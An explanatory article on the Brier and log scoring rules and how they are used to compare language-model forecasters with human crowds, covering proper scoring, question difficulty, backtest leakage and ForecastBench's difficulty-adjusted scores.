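# Brier and log scores in judging language models as forecasters

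## What the Brier and log scores measure, and why question difficulty matters

The Brier score and the logarithmic score, or log score, grade a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950 for rain forecasts, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. Researchers now use both to grade forecasts by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model how likely certain events are, check what happened, and compare the model's average score with that of a human crowd, professional forecasters, or superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

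Average scores are hard to compare because they depend on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions, and difficulty often has the larger effect.

### The two formulas

A binary forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date. One example, from Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), is whether the official US report for March 2026 would show consumer prices up by at least 4% on the year. The question "resolves" when someone checks the outcome against the wording and records a yes or a no. Write f for the forecast probability of yes, and o for the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then:

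Brier score = (f − o)²

Log score = ln f if the answer is yes, and ln(1 − f) if it is no

A forecaster's score on a set of questions is the average of its scores on the individual questions. If a model gives an 80% chance of yes and the answer is yes, its Brier score is 0.04 and its log score is −0.22. If the answer is no, they are 0.64 and −1.61. Lower Brier scores are better, but so are higher log scores (closer to zero). To avoid confusion, many papers flip the sign of the log score and report log loss, where lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69, whatever the answers are.

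Older papers may report Brier scores on a different scale. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for both answers, rain and no rain, so the score ran from 0 to 2. On yes/no questions this two-sided score is double the one above, so a 0.20 in one paper and a 0.10 in another may describe equally good forecasts. The two-sided version was still the basis of scoring in the four-year geopolitical tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, that Merkle and Hartman (2018) analyse in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*.

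### Why both scores reward honest probabilities

Brier worried that a bad scoring system tempts forecasters into "playing the system" by reporting something other than what they think. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score passes, and the proof takes one line. Suppose the true probability of yes is p. The forecaster scores (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

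p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecast f affects the expected Brier score only through (f − p)², which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. A forecast that is 10 percentage points too high or too low adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the value of p.

The log score is also strictly proper. The expected log loss is −p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Setting its slope to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which holds only at f = p, and the expected loss rises on both sides of that point.

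Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, rewards forecasters for rounding their answers to 0 or 100%. Its expected value is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. This is a straight line in f, so the forecast with the lowest expected error is nearly always 0 or 100%. If the true probability is 60%, forecasting 60% gives an expected error of 0.48, while forecasting 100% gives 0.40. At exactly 50%, every forecast from 0 to 100% has the same expected error, as Hoessly (2025) shows in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*.

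Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honest probabilities, but this may not give them the best chance of winning a prize based on that score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that if only first place wins a prize, a contestant in third place near the end has good reason to gamble on extreme probabilities instead of reporting honest ones.

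### Where the two scores disagree

Both rules reward forecasting the true probabilities, but the choice between them still matters because no one forecasts perfectly. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) stresses that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders, because each rule penalizes errors differently.

The Brier and log scores differ mostly near 0 and 100%. Suppose one forecaster says 52% when the true probability is 50%, and another says 3% when it is 1%. Both are two points off, and on average each error adds 0.0004 to the Brier score. The 52% forecast adds about 0.0008 to the log loss, while the 3% forecast adds about 0.009, more than ten times as much. The log score penalizes the second error more because going from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds.

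Overconfidence makes this vivid. Take 100 questions of which 98 resolve yes. One forecaster says 99.99% every time, another says 90% every time.

| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99.99% | 0.020 | 0.184 |
| Always 90% | 0.026 | 0.149 |

The Brier score favours the near-certain forecaster, whose forecasts are closer to the real rate of 98%. Log loss favours the cautious one, because the near-certain forecaster's two misses each add 9.2 to its total and make up almost all of it. Which ranking is right depends on what the forecasts are for. A bookmaker who offers odds of 10,000 to 1 against events that happen 2% of the time will go broke, and the log score is the better guide to that risk. For a reader who wants a rough sense of what is likely, the Brier ranking is easier to defend.

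A forecast of 0% for something that happens has a log score of minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. Language models sometimes answer 0% or 100%, so evaluators often cap forecasts just short of those values. Turtel and colleagues confine them to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so no single question can score below about −6.9. The cap can also change which forecaster ranks higher. In the table above, it would lower 99.99% to 99.9%, which reduces the near-certain forecaster's log loss to 0.139 and reverses the ranking. Two papers that both report "the log score" may therefore rank the same forecasters differently because they cap forecasts at different points.

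The Brier and log scores also differ on questions with three or more possible answers. The log score depends only on the probability given to the result that occurred, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability over the other results. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a football match. One forecaster gave Brazil 55% and a draw 45%, while another gave Brazil 50% and split the rest between a draw and a loss. The first gets the better log score, but the second gets the better Brier score. This difference does not arise when there are only two possible answers.

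The choice of rule also matters, a little, when the score doubles as a training signal. In their August 2026 study, Turtel and colleagues took GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained five versions of it on 7,076 resolved questions about news events. Each version earned its reward under a different strictly proper rule. On 965 fresh questions the Brier-trained version had the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the log-trained one. The log-trained version had the best log score and the lowest calibration error. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time.)

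Each of the two versions came first on its own measure, but the Brier-trained version's lead did not hold up when the researchers repeated the training three times for each rule. In those repeats, the log-trained versions were slightly ahead on the Brier score too, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and on average they kept their advantage in calibration. All five original versions beat the untrained model's 0.186, by much more than the results of the Brier and log rewards differed from each other.

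### Why an average depends on the questions

In the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (f − p)², the forecaster controls only (f − p)². The other term, p(1 − p), depends only on the question and remains even for a perfect forecaster. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.24 at p = 0.6, and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it "irreducible randomness".

Question difficulty can affect a Brier score more than forecasting error does. Hoessly calculates that being 10 points off adds 0.01 to a forecaster's expected score, while moving a perfect forecaster from questions with a true probability of 10% to questions at 20% adds 0.07. Log loss also depends on difficulty. A perfect forecaster's expected log loss is 0.20 on questions at 95% and 0.67 on questions at 60%.

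Suppose two forecasters choose different questions. One always gives the true probability, and the other is always off by 10 percentage points, saying 85% when the true probability is 95% and 70% when it is 60%. The first answers mostly hard questions and the second mostly easy ones.

| | Easy question (p = 0.95) | Hard question (p = 0.6) | Mix answered | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.0475 | 0.24 | 80% hard, 20% easy | about 0.20 |
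| Off by 0.1 | 0.0575 | 0.25 | 20% hard, 80% easy | about 0.10 |

The perfect forecaster is better in both columns but has twice the Brier score. Asking each forecaster more questions, even ten thousand, would only make the averages produce this wrong ranking more reliably.

Hoessly's simulations produce the same reversal with probabilities from real health data. A model of osteoporosis with every prediction 10 points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while a perfect model of who smokes had one of 0.168. Osteoporosis was much rarer in the data than smoking, at 7% of people compared with 26%.

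Matching question sets by how often the answer is yes doesn't make them equally difficult. Hoessly compares two sets in which the answer is yes half the time. In one, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and in the other they bunch around the middle. Forecasts with errors of up to 20 points had a Brier score of 0.179 on the first set, while forecasts that matched the true probabilities exactly had a worse score of 0.200 on the second.

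A standard way of taking an average Brier score apart runs into the same difficulty. The meteorologist Allan Murphy devised it in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and the average equals

uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all questions that resolved yes. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened, so it measures miscalibration and zero is best. Resolution, which here doesn't refer to a question resolving, measures how much the share of yes answers varies between the groups. Someone who always states the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The distinction matters in practice because, as Zhu and Ebert note in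 their guidance on verifying forecasts, a statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot add missing resolution.

For the forecaster who said 90% when 98 of 100 questions resolved yes, uncertainty is 0.0196, reliability is 0.0064 and resolution is zero, which gives the 0.026 in the earlier table. Uncertainty is an unreliable measure of difficulty on a mixed set of questions because it depends on their wording. Suppose half of those 100 questions are reversed, for example from "will the government survive?" to "will the government fall?". If each half contains one of the two questions that resolved no, the share of yes answers falls from 98% to 50% and uncertainty rises from 0.0196 to 0.25, though the questions are no harder to predict. Merkle and Hartman raise this objection to using Murphy's split on tournaments with varied topics, where it is arbitrary which answer counts as "yes".

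Skill scores, another attempted fix, measure performance relative to a reference forecast, such as always giving 50% or always giving the overall rate. For the Brier score, the skill score is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference's score), so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. In the two-forecaster example, a reference of 50% doesn't help, because it divides both averages by the same 0.25. Using each set's overall yes rate as the reference gives the perfect forecaster 0.089 and the worse one 0.091, which removes nearly all of the false gap but still ranks the worse forecaster first.

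*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) also shows that skill scores of this kind are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonest reports shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. MacKay writes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments". ForecastBench, a benchmark of language models, is nevertheless designed to allow such comparisons. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, then converts the result to a 0–100 scale, the Brier Index.

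### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

The clean solution is to have both forecasters answer the same questions and average the difference between their scores on each one. Their expected Brier scores on a question contain the same p(1 − p) term, which cancels and leaves the difference between their squared errors, so the comparison doesn't require knowing p. The peer and head-to-head scores of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, apply the same idea to log scores.

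Luck does not cancel, however. Suppose the true probability is 60%, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. If the answer is yes, the 70% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.07. If it is no, the 60% forecast has the better score by 0.13. The worse forecaster therefore scores better on most such questions, although the better forecaster has an average advantage of 0.01. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten times that advantage.

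Averaging over n independent questions divides that noise by the square root of n. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average is 0.1/√n, and a gap of 0.017 reaches two standard errors (the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously) at about 140 questions. A gap of 0.01 needs 400 questions. The assumed 0.1 is reasonable for forecasters who mostly agree, because MacKay shows that the standard deviation per question cannot exceed the root-mean-square distance between the two sets of forecasts.

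Simulations give similar results for the log score. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* repeatedly compares a perfect forecaster with noisy ones, applying a standard significance test to their paired scores. With 100 questions, the test detected even a fairly large gap in skill less than half the time. Those questions were independent, but real sets tend to contain clusters, such as a dozen questions that all depend on one election, which provide much less information than a dozen questions about separate events.

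Ranking many forecasters by score is less reliable than comparing two. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. When two contestants were compared, the more accurate one usually won. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with 15 points 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly identical forecasts and so got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many who were moderately wrong made errors that happened to improve their scores. The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently, which is doubtful for forecasters who all read the same news.

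## Models against human crowds: the studies of Halawi, Schoenegger and others

*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) reports an early comparison of a language model with a human crowd. The researchers entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 people. Of its 51 questions, 23 had yes/no answers, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon. For each question, GPT-4 received the background text and a prompt to act as a superforecaster, and made one forecast. The researchers compared this with the crowd's median forecast at the end of the same day, so the crowd couldn't benefit from later news.

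GPT-4 had an average Brier score of 0.20, against 0.07 for the crowd. The crowd was closer to the outcome on 18 of the 23 questions. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would have a 0.3% chance of occurring, according to a t-test. GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50% (p = 0.23).

### Adding search, training and averaging

GPT-4 had little information about recent events beyond the background text. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news and tested it on far more questions. They used a backtest, in which the questions have already resolved but the model is meant to have only information from before they did.

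The researchers gathered 48,754 questions from five platforms: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. They kept only yes/no questions and removed any that were badly defined, too personal or of little interest to forecasters, which left 5,516. The test set contained 914 questions that opened after June 1, 2023. That was later than the models' training cutoff, the date when their training data is supposed to end. The researchers used the other 4,602 questions, which had all resolved before June 1, for training and tuning.

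For each test question, the system made forecasts as of up to five past dates, spaced between the question's opening and its scheduled close. Using the actual resolution date as the endpoint would have leaked information, because a question of the form "will this happen by December?" resolves early only if the answer is yes.

On each date, a model wrote search queries for the main question and for smaller questions related to it, and two news services returned articles. GPT-3.5 discarded the irrelevant articles and summarised the rest. A newer version of GPT-4 then read up to 15 summaries, listed arguments for and against the event, and weighed them to make an estimate. It checked the estimate for overconfidence and compared it with how often similar events had happened.

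The researchers also fine-tuned a second version of GPT-4, training it further on selected examples. They had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 produce 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on the training questions, and kept only those that beat the crowd's Brier score. This filter favours overconfidence, because once the outcome is known, a more extreme forecast on the right side always scores better. To limit that, they dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast. The fine-tuned model therefore learned partly from human forecasts. The researchers used the 6,000 most recent of the 13,253 remaining examples.

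The final forecast combined three answers from each version of GPT-4, using an average that discounts extreme values. It had a Brier score of 0.179, against the crowd's 0.149. Without search or fine-tuning, the system scored 0.206. Adding search lowered the score to 0.186, and fine-tuning lowered it further to 0.179.

| Forecasts included | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
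| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| All three selection conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

The abstract says the system nears the crowd. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, objected in its September 2024 critique *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that the paper elsewhere calls a difference of 0.02 "a large margin".

The last row of the table is the "selective setting", in which the system scored better than the crowd. It counted only forecasts that met three conditions: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the date was among the first three, and the search found at least five relevant articles. Halawi and colleagues chose these conditions using earlier questions and then applied them to the test set, which is fair. People on forecasting platforms also choose which questions to answer.

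But limiting the comparison to forecasts where the crowd gave between 30% and 70% removed most of the crowd's advantage. In that range, a well-calibrated crowd has an expected Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25, however much it knows about other questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 in this selective setting, 0.003 worse than the crowd and 0.010 worse than the system. On the forecasts outside the range, the table implies scores of roughly 0.05 for the crowd and 0.12 for the system. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence was strong, and the researchers suspected that safety training had taught the models to hedge.

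The lead was also small, at more than 1.5 standard errors but short of the usual two. The researchers acknowledged that their standard errors were probably too low because they treated repeated forecasts on the same question as independent. When the crowd was unsure, the system had led by 0.047 on the earlier questions, but that condition alone gave a lead of 0.002 on the test set.

An average of the system's and the crowd's forecasts, with the crowd's weighted four times as heavily, scored 0.146. This was slightly better than the crowd alone, which suggests that the system's forecasts contained some information that the crowd's lacked.

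### Twelve models against 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tried the simpler approach of combining forecasts from many models. They took 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Within 48 hours of each question opening, they asked twelve models for three forecasts each, then compared the median of these forecasts with the median human forecast from around the same time. The tournament had 925 human participants, though not all answered every question.

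The models scored 0.20 and the humans 0.19. The models did better than always answering 50% (p = 0.026), and their scores did not differ significantly from the humans' (p = 0.85).

Failing to find a difference between two forecasters is much weaker than showing that they are equally good. With only 31 questions, the gap between the two scores had a standard error of about 0.04, so the result is compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.09 to a model lead of about 0.07. The test could easily have missed a human lead of 0.03, like the one in Halawi and colleagues' study. It also treated the two sets of scores as separate samples, although both came from the same questions. A paired test would usually be more sensitive.

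To show equality, researchers have to decide how large a difference they can ignore, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Schoenegger and colleagues added such an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance. They set the limit at 0.081, about half a standard deviation of the scores. The result passed the test, but they called the limit "quite wide".

FutureSearch shows how wide the equivalence margin is. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, only 0.06 worse than the human crowd, so given enough questions those two would also pass the same equivalence test. So would superforecasters and the ordinary participants of Good Judgment Open, whose combined forecasts score 0.146 and 0.195 respectively by FutureSearch's figures.

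The human crowd also scored much worse than the one GPT-4 had faced a few months earlier, at 0.19 compared with 0.07, while the model side scored 0.20 both times. The apparent tie therefore depended on the human crowd's worse score. The models' unchanged score doesn't show that they had failed to improve, because the questions were different.

Results also depend on the kind of human crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a group of models did much worse than a prediction market. The paper argues that this is compatible with the earlier study's result, because the people in that study made their forecasts at about the same time and interacted little, while market traders bet repeatedly and react to each other and to news.

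The twelve models also leaned towards yes. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. The researchers compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found the opposite bias, with models tending to rate most events as unlikely. This bias can improve a model's score when most answers are no, even if the model doesn't give higher probabilities to the events that are more likely.

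In a second study on the same 31 questions, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and asked them to reconsider. Both improved, but averaging each model's first forecast with the human median worked better.

| | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Simple average with the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

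Seeing the human forecasts made the models more accurate, but simply averaging the human and model forecasts worked better. The improvement shows how much a model's score can depend on human judgment if the model can look up a crowd forecast or market price.

### How answers leak into backtests

In both of Schoenegger's studies, the models forecast events that had not yet happened. A backtest is faster because the answers are already available, but it is valid only if no later information reaches the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways such information can reach the model.

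Sometimes the selection of questions reveals the answer. One question asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. If it resolved by January 2024, when the test period ended, the answer had to be yes. A model that detects it is being backtested could infer this without any information about Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions had this fault. If the system's score on those questions had improved from 0.25 to a perfect 0, its overall average would have improved by less than 0.01. That is much smaller than the crowd's lead, but larger than the system's lead in the selective setting. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model exploited the fault, and recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

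Training cutoffs are unreliable as well. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no information about later events. When the researchers' prompt gave its cutoff as November, it described a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi on November 15. They could not confirm that its training data ran past October, since newspapers had discussed the visit that month and the date might have been a guess. Using a model's release date as the limit is safer but leaves fewer resolved questions to test on.

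Search is probably the most serious problem. Developers often restrict a search engine to pages from before the forecast date, but websites update old articles without changing the date, and sidebars on old pages show current headlines. Search engines also use later data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

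*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such leaks are. The researchers collected about 100 pages from Google for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings on 134 pages.

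| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page giving strong later evidence | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page giving the answer | 41% | 55% |

They also measured how leaks affected forecasts, using 93 questions from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.244 without any search results and 0.242 with only leak-free pages. With only the pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer, it scored 0.108.

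This probably overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer, and they showed the model the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones a real search would return. Leaks were also less common for recent questions. When the date limit fell in 2021, 46% of Google's pages contained later information, compared with 27% when it fell in 2025. Halawi and colleagues ran their searches within months of the events, so web pages had less time to change. Still, search provided most of their system's improvement, and their study can't show how much of that came from leaks.

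Checking the content of search results helps keep out later information. The benchmark *OracleProto* (2026) removes results that contain such information, and an audit of 10,000 remaining results found leaks in only 1.37%. But a system may read many pages for each question. If leaks occurred at random, 50 pages would have about a 50% chance of including at least one, though it might not reveal the answer.

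### Recalibrating only the model

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a US research group, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. It used GPT-4o with web search and a detailed prompt. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which the bot's accuracy was 87.7% and the crowd's was 87.0%. Accuracy usually means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%. It is not a proper score, because it gives a forecast of 51% the same credit as one of 99%.

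The bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before recalibration and 0.0934 after it, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on forecasting bots. The method, Platt scaling, starts with the odds that a forecast implies and transforms their logarithm:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Researchers choose a and b to fit questions with known answers. If a is above 1, forecasts move towards 0% or 100%, which helps a forecaster who is too cautious. If b is below 0, all forecasts move towards no, which corrects a bias towards yes.

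Recalibration is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, as long as researchers fit it on questions outside the test, but in the original comparison only the bot's forecasts were recalibrated. FutureSearch points out that the bot beat the crowd only after this step, and asks whether it would still have won if the human forecasts had been recalibrated too. The original comparison didn't test that. A fair comparison would leave both sides uncorrected or recalibrate both using earlier questions.

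The difference between the bot and the crowd was also too small to show reliably which forecast better. Recalibration changed the bot's score by 0.0065, enough to move it from behind the crowd to ahead. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, as assumed in the earlier examples, its average over 177 questions would have a standard error of about 0.0075. The bot's deficit before recalibration and its lead afterwards would then both be smaller than one standard error.

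Critics soon also found signs of leakage. In the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong post announcing the bot, one reader described searching for news of an Israeli attack on Iran, with results limited to before October 2023. The first result was dated 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Danny Halawi, who had worked on the five-platform study, found that GPT-4o could name the person who became speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

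Halawi also ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. One commenter wanted someone else to check this rerun before trusting it, but the gap was several times larger than any change recalibration had made in the original test.

### A crowd score from different questions

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve newer models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3 did best on the main set of 334 questions, with a Brier score of 0.1352. Lu gives the human crowd's score as 0.149 and concludes that models had "surpassed the level of a human crowd".

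That 0.149 comes from Halawi and colleagues and is the score of a different crowd on 914 different questions, most of them from platforms other than Metaculus. Lu acknowledges that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, but treats them as a rough guide.

The guide fails here because the questions from 2023 and 2024 may differ in difficulty, even when they come from the same platform. On the Metaculus questions alone, Halawi and colleagues' crowd scored 0.104, which would put o3 well behind. Their own system, built on GPT-4, scored 0.134 on those questions, which would make o3 no better than a system from the year before. None of these comparisons is sound, so the study can't show whether o3 beat the crowd.

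Lu took more care over leakage. Lu found the news articles for the main set through a later search with a date limit, but collected those for the other 130 questions on the day each question opened. Scores on the two sets were similar (o3 scored 0.1375 on the second), so there was little sign that leaks had improved the main result.

The paper also compares the models with experts whom Metaculus had paid to forecast some of the same questions. The experts' score of 0.0225 is far better than o3's 0.1352, but it is a median across questions, while o3's is an average. The median ignores how bad the worst misses are. It is also not a proper score, because a forecaster who rounds every answer to 0 or 100% gets a perfect median of zero by being right on more than half the questions.

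The experts' average was 0.1573 on the main set, slightly worse than o3's, and 0.1222 on the smaller set, slightly better than o3's. The experts had answered only 157 of the 334 questions in the main set and 41 of the 130 in the smaller one, so their averages and o3's cover different questions. Scoring o3 on just the questions the experts answered would have given a fair comparison.

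## ForecastBench: scoring forecasters who answered different questions

Lu's comparison failed because the model and the human crowd had answered different questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, faces the same problem in every round. New models keep joining and answer new questions, while the superforecasters they are compared with last made forecasts in July 2024. The institute therefore estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores accordingly.

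### The questions and the first round

Every two weeks, ForecastBench releases 500 yes/no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers or looked them up. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half, the dataset questions, from data series such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27, 2025 than in an average 30 days of the previous year.

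Forecasters give one probability for each market question but up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The market and dataset halves count equally towards the overall score. The organisers draw up each question set ten days before forecasts are due and record the current price, or crowd forecast, for every market question. Many models' prompts include this value.

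In the first human round of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), held in July 2024, everyone forecast from the same 200 questions. The median forecast of 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of 17 language models. The superforecasters' lead over both was significant (p < 0.001). Claude's prompt included the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

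By October 2025, the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd, behind many newer models. Because those models had answered later questions, the institute could no longer rank everyone by raw Brier scores.

### Adjusting for difficulty

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), seven models answered the same questions. The choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of model for 0.5%, though these shares depend on which models are included.

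In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For dataset questions, they estimate difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, which splits each score into two parts and an error:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The question effect is the estimated difficulty, and the adjustment subtracts it from the raw score. Forecasters with no questions in common can then be compared through others who overlap with both. In this simplified example, the scores are invented:

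| | July 2024 questions | 2025 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | – | 0.17 |

The older model scored 0.06 worse on the 2025 questions, so the method treats them as 0.06 harder. Subtracting 0.06 from the newer model's score of 0.17 gives 0.11. This adjustment narrows its gap with the superforecasters, who scored 0.10, from 0.07 to 0.01.

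This adjustment works only if the older model was equally good both times. Suppose 0.02 of the decline came from its knowledge going out of date. The 2025 questions are then only 0.04 harder, and the newer model's adjusted score should be 0.13, which triples its distance from the superforecasters. Using many older models averages out their individual luck, but not a decline they all share.

To limit this problem, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model's training cutoff is more than a year old. Linking 2024 to 2026 therefore requires a series of models, each overlapping with the next, and errors can build up across the series. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues describe their relative performance as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

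On the tournament leaderboard, which is open to systems with search and other tools, market questions don't need this chain because their difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market price is 70% and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a raw score of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05, while one who matched the market has an adjusted score of zero. ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores.

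This comparison measures every forecaster against the market, so it assumes that the market was about as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. Dominus (2026) analysed the benchmark's public data in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, and found that forecasters do better against the market when its price is near 50%. A set with many such questions could therefore make whoever answered it look more skilled than they are. This hardly matters for the superforecasters, because correcting for their mix of questions changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

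The institute also tested the method in simulations, where it knew each forecaster's true skill. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. The adjustment clearly helps, though a simulation can't show how much real models' skill drifts over two years.

Running new systems on the July 2024 questions avoids the chain, and the *AIA Forecaster* (2025) technical report includes such a test. But those questions have since resolved, so the test is a backtest. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one backtest on resolved ForecastBench rounds in which a bot scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, but it doesn't accept such results as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster. Comparing the two on the same live questions would require new forecasts from superforecasters.

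### The Brier Index

Under the new scoring, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated this trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Few readers have a feel for what a gap of 0.02 means. In early 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a different scale:

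Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets 100, someone who always answers 50% gets 50, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 0. At the time, superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems scored 67.9. A forecaster would score 70.6 by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. The score is not the percentage of forecasts that were right.

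Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index is strictly proper because the Brier score is. Two readers pointed out that this was wrong, and a correction followed on March 5. On a single question, the index's square root turns the squared error into absolute error, which rewards forecasters for rounding to 0 or 100%. This incentive weakens as the number of questions grows. In their calculation for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report was very close to 70%, and ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions.

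The mistake didn't affect the ranking. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, and taking square roots can't change which of two averages is smaller. Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would rank forecasters by absolute error, which could give a different order.

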